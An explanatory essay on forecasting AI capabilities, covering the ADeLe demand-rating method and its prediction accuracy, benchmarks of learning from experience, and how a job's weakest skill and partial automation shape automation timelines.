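A task unlike any existing benchmark has no earlier scores from which to estimate a difficulty and a slope. One solution is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which rates what the task demands and compares that with what a model can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2026.

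They collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A language model rated each question on 18 scales, using written descriptions of levels 0 to 5, and they compared a sample of its ratings with people's. Five scales cover kinds of knowledge. Others cover skills such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and one, called volume, measures how long the task would take a person. On the spatial reasoning scale, copying text between documents is level 0, picturing where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing instructions for assembling a complex mechanical device is level 5.

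The team then gave the questions to AI models. To measure a model's spatial reasoning, for example, they took the questions that demanded at least as much spatial reasoning as any other ability and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Its 18 abilities make up its capability profile.

Suppose a question needs level 3 in both mathematics and natural science. One model has an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in science, while another has 3.5 in both. Both average 3.5, so a forecast based on that single number would give them the same chance of answering correctly. But the second model is more likely to succeed, because the first doesn't know enough science.

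The method is also weakest for very uneven models. A question at level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in science counts only towards the mathematics score. The first model would probably fail it because it lacks the science, which would lower its mathematics score.

A program learns how one model's success has depended on the ratings and uses this to predict the model's success on new questions. The ADeLe Team measures the accuracy of these predictions with AUROC. This is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

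| AI model | New questions from tasks already seen | Questions from unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The small drop on unseen tasks is the most impressive result. Zhou and colleagues also tried programs that predicted success from the wording of a question, without any ratings. Those did about as well on familiar tasks but much worse on unseen ones. However, the 63 tasks come from only 20 benchmarks, so an unseen task could closely resemble tasks the program had seen.

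Good prediction also doesn't show that AI has 18 separate capabilities. Hard questions often rate high on several scales at once, so some of the accuracy probably comes from overall difficulty. The ADeLe Team says that one dimension predicts much less well than many, but also that volume, which resembles METR's task length, was very predictive. The team also found that the initial choice of scales matters little if researchers then fit a predictive model to real results. If a different set of scales would predict about as well, the success of this set isn't evidence that it is the right one.

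The profiles are better evidence of separate abilities. Models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Models trained to write out long reasoning had an advantage in quantitative and logical reasoning, abstraction, and understanding people's minds. Developers can choose size and reasoning training separately, so a large model that knows a lot and a smaller one that reasons well could have the same overall score. That score alone would not be enough to forecast how either would do on a history quiz.

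The ratings can also show forecasters when a benchmark tests something other than what its name suggests. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks were designed to measure with what their questions demand. In nine cases, including questions from the LSAT and SAT (American law school and college admission tests), the two did not overlap at all.

The table's average covers 15 models, all from January 2025 or earlier. The strongest, o1, has an ECI of 143, which is 31 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the 15 is a Claude or Gemini model. The questions are text-only and don't allow tools. No question is rated above 5, a level that the best models have since passed on every scale. To predict how a current model will do on clocks or on a week of programming, the team would need harder questions and new scales.

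### Learning from experience

ADeLe fails when success depends on something that none of its scales describes. Getting better with practice may be one such ability. ADeLe has a scale for learning and abstraction, but each of its questions stands alone, so a model has no chance to improve over many attempts.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench, released in July 2026, tests whether models learn from experience by having them play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Bogaart and colleagues report little evidence that models learn from their mistakes. The ECI may still predict which model plays best, though their summary gives no ranking to confirm this. It can't predict which model learns fastest while hardly any of them learn, because there is almost no difference in learning to predict.

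This is the same limitation of factor analysis. If a developer finds a way to make models learn from play, the first model that learns this way might have an ordinary ECI, and the index would not have predicted the new ability.

### When one weak skill holds up a job

Even a reliable time horizon isn't a forecast for jobs. METR explains that an eight-hour horizon means work that a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours, without the background that an experienced employee has. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. The EBR-bench result makes the lack of background more serious, because a new hire gains that background within months, whereas a model that doesn't learn from experience will still lack it unless someone writes down everything the model needs to know.

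In *The Shape of AI*, from December 2025, Ethan Mollick argues that a system is only as good as its worst components. AI might become far better than people at some tasks without ever being able to do everything people do. Mollick uses the term "reverse salient", from the historian of technology Thomas Hughes, for the one technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. His example is memory, because language models don't permanently learn from new tasks.

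Unevenness can make a large difference to forecast dates. Suppose a job needs three skills, each at an eight-hour horizon, and a model has reached 40 hours in the first, one hour in the second and 10 minutes in the third. The third horizon must still grow 48-fold, or 5.6 doublings.

| Horizon now | Doublings needed | Time at one doubling per 4 months | Time at one doubling per 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
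| 40 hours | None | Already there | Already there |
| 1 hour | 3 | 12 months | 5 years |
| 10 minutes | 5.6 | 22 months | Over 9 years |

The geometric mean of the three skills' horizons is about 1.9 hours. Forecasting from that average at the faster pace gives about eight months until AI is ready for the job. Forecasting from the weakest skill gives 22 months, or over nine years if that skill improves as slowly as METR found for self-driving. Most of the gap between eight months and nine years comes from the weakest skill's doubling time, which the average horizon doesn't include.

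The dates also depend on the level of reliability. The table uses 50% horizons, and according to Metavert, recent models' 80% horizons are about four to ten times shorter. Reaching eight hours at 80% would therefore take another two or three doublings, or about a year at the faster pace and up to five and a half years at the slower one.

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans also shift forecasts more for skills that improve slowly. ErnestScribbler found an error of a factor of 2.3 plausible for METR's horizons, which is equivalent to 1.2 doublings. That would move the forecast date by about five months for a skill whose horizon doubles every four months, and by two years for one whose horizon doubles every 20 months.

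The table would be too pessimistic if Fithian's finding about short tasks applied to the weakest skill. The step from 10 minutes to 30 would then require almost no further progress, leaving four doublings instead of 5.6. But the finding comes from software tasks, and the weakest skill in a job is likely to be something other than software.

### Partial automation

The weakest skill determines when AI can do a job alone. Long before that, people can hand over the parts that AI does well and keep the rest. How much faster the work then gets depends on how much of it AI speeds up:

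speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Here, s is the share of working time that AI affects, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the whole job gets done 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would get done only twice as fast.

Software development may be an example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Suppose the 180% increase means that coding became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else, such as testing and deciding what to build, took as long as before. The formula then gives 30% more releases if coding was about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%.

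Other explanations also fit the numbers. Developers may put more code into each release, start more projects they never publish, or need more time to turn extra code into products. The study was about people working with AI, so a bottleneck may lie in how companies approve and sell software rather than in a skill the models lack.

The same formula applies to AI research, where the stakes are highest because faster research could produce better models, which would speed up research further. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Those last two rates average 52%, but if a project needed one success of each kind, failures were independent, and nobody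 corrected mistakes, the agents would finish only about 20% of projects (0.79 × 0.25).

OpenAI expects to overcome this unevenness soon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built the equivalent of a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code its researchers write, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

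Cotra looks at the overall pace of progress instead. If the recent acceleration of research at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Weakness in one skill could delay this, but Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

That is evidence against a nearby bottleneck, but not against a more distant one. If choosing directions and judging results took 20% of researchers' time and people had to keep doing it, research could never go more than five times as fast. METR estimates a speed-up of about two for Anthropic, which is still well below that limit and would require the other 80% of the work to go only 2.7 times as fast.

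Judgment could well be such a bottleneck. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a skill that is hard to train with rewards. Developers might still find a way to train it, or models might improve at it through transfer from other domains. A forecast of automated research needs an estimate of how likely either is, and neither the ECI nor a software horizon provides one.

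### How fast do lagging skills catch up?

Mollick discusses the writer Tomas Pueyo's view that AI's growth will outweigh its unevenness. On this view, human ability is mostly fixed while AI keeps improving, so AI could eventually surpass people even at the things it is relatively bad at. For example, shopkeeping might be one of an AI's weaker skills and still be something it does better than any person.

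There is good evidence that this happens. Clock-reading improved quickly, and mathematics went from a weakness of language models to one of their greatest strengths. Developers also have a reason to work on whatever stands in the way of a valuable product, which is how weak skills would catch up under the contingent explanation of why abilities rise together. A skill that started at 10 minutes and doubled every two months, the fastest pace METR found in any domain, would reach eight hours in 11 months instead of 22.

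But the gaps that closed quickly aren't a fair sample. Reading a clock has one correct answer, so developers could measure progress and train for it directly. Self-driving has improved much more slowly despite years of investment. Mollick thinks the memory problem may also be harder than researchers expect, and the early results of EBR-bench give no sign that developers had solved it by July 2026.

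A reasonable compromise is to use one trend for all domains and give each domain its own offset. This fits METR's finding that horizons grew at similar rates in most domains but differed greatly in level. Each domain's horizon is then the software horizon divided by a fixed factor. If horizons double every four months, a domain with a factor of 10 lags software by about 13 months, and one with a factor of 1,000 lags by about 40 months.

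Such forecasts can be wrong because they assume a fixed factor. The single-factor model would produce one if longer tasks became harder at the same rate in every domain, but the assumption fails for self-driving, where the trend is much slower. The four-axis index avoids this problem by giving each axis its own trend, but it then has to estimate four trends from the same scarce data.

Computer use would be a good test of whether the offsets between domains stay fixed. In March 2025, its time horizon was about 50 times shorter than that of software. If that factor still holds and the software horizon is now about 40 hours, models should succeed at 48-minute computer tasks half the time. Their computer-use horizon should reach eight hours in about 13 months, around the beginning of 2028. If a new measurement gave 10 minutes or five hours, a forecaster would have to estimate a separate trend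 for computer use and have reason to doubt fixed offsets in other domains too.
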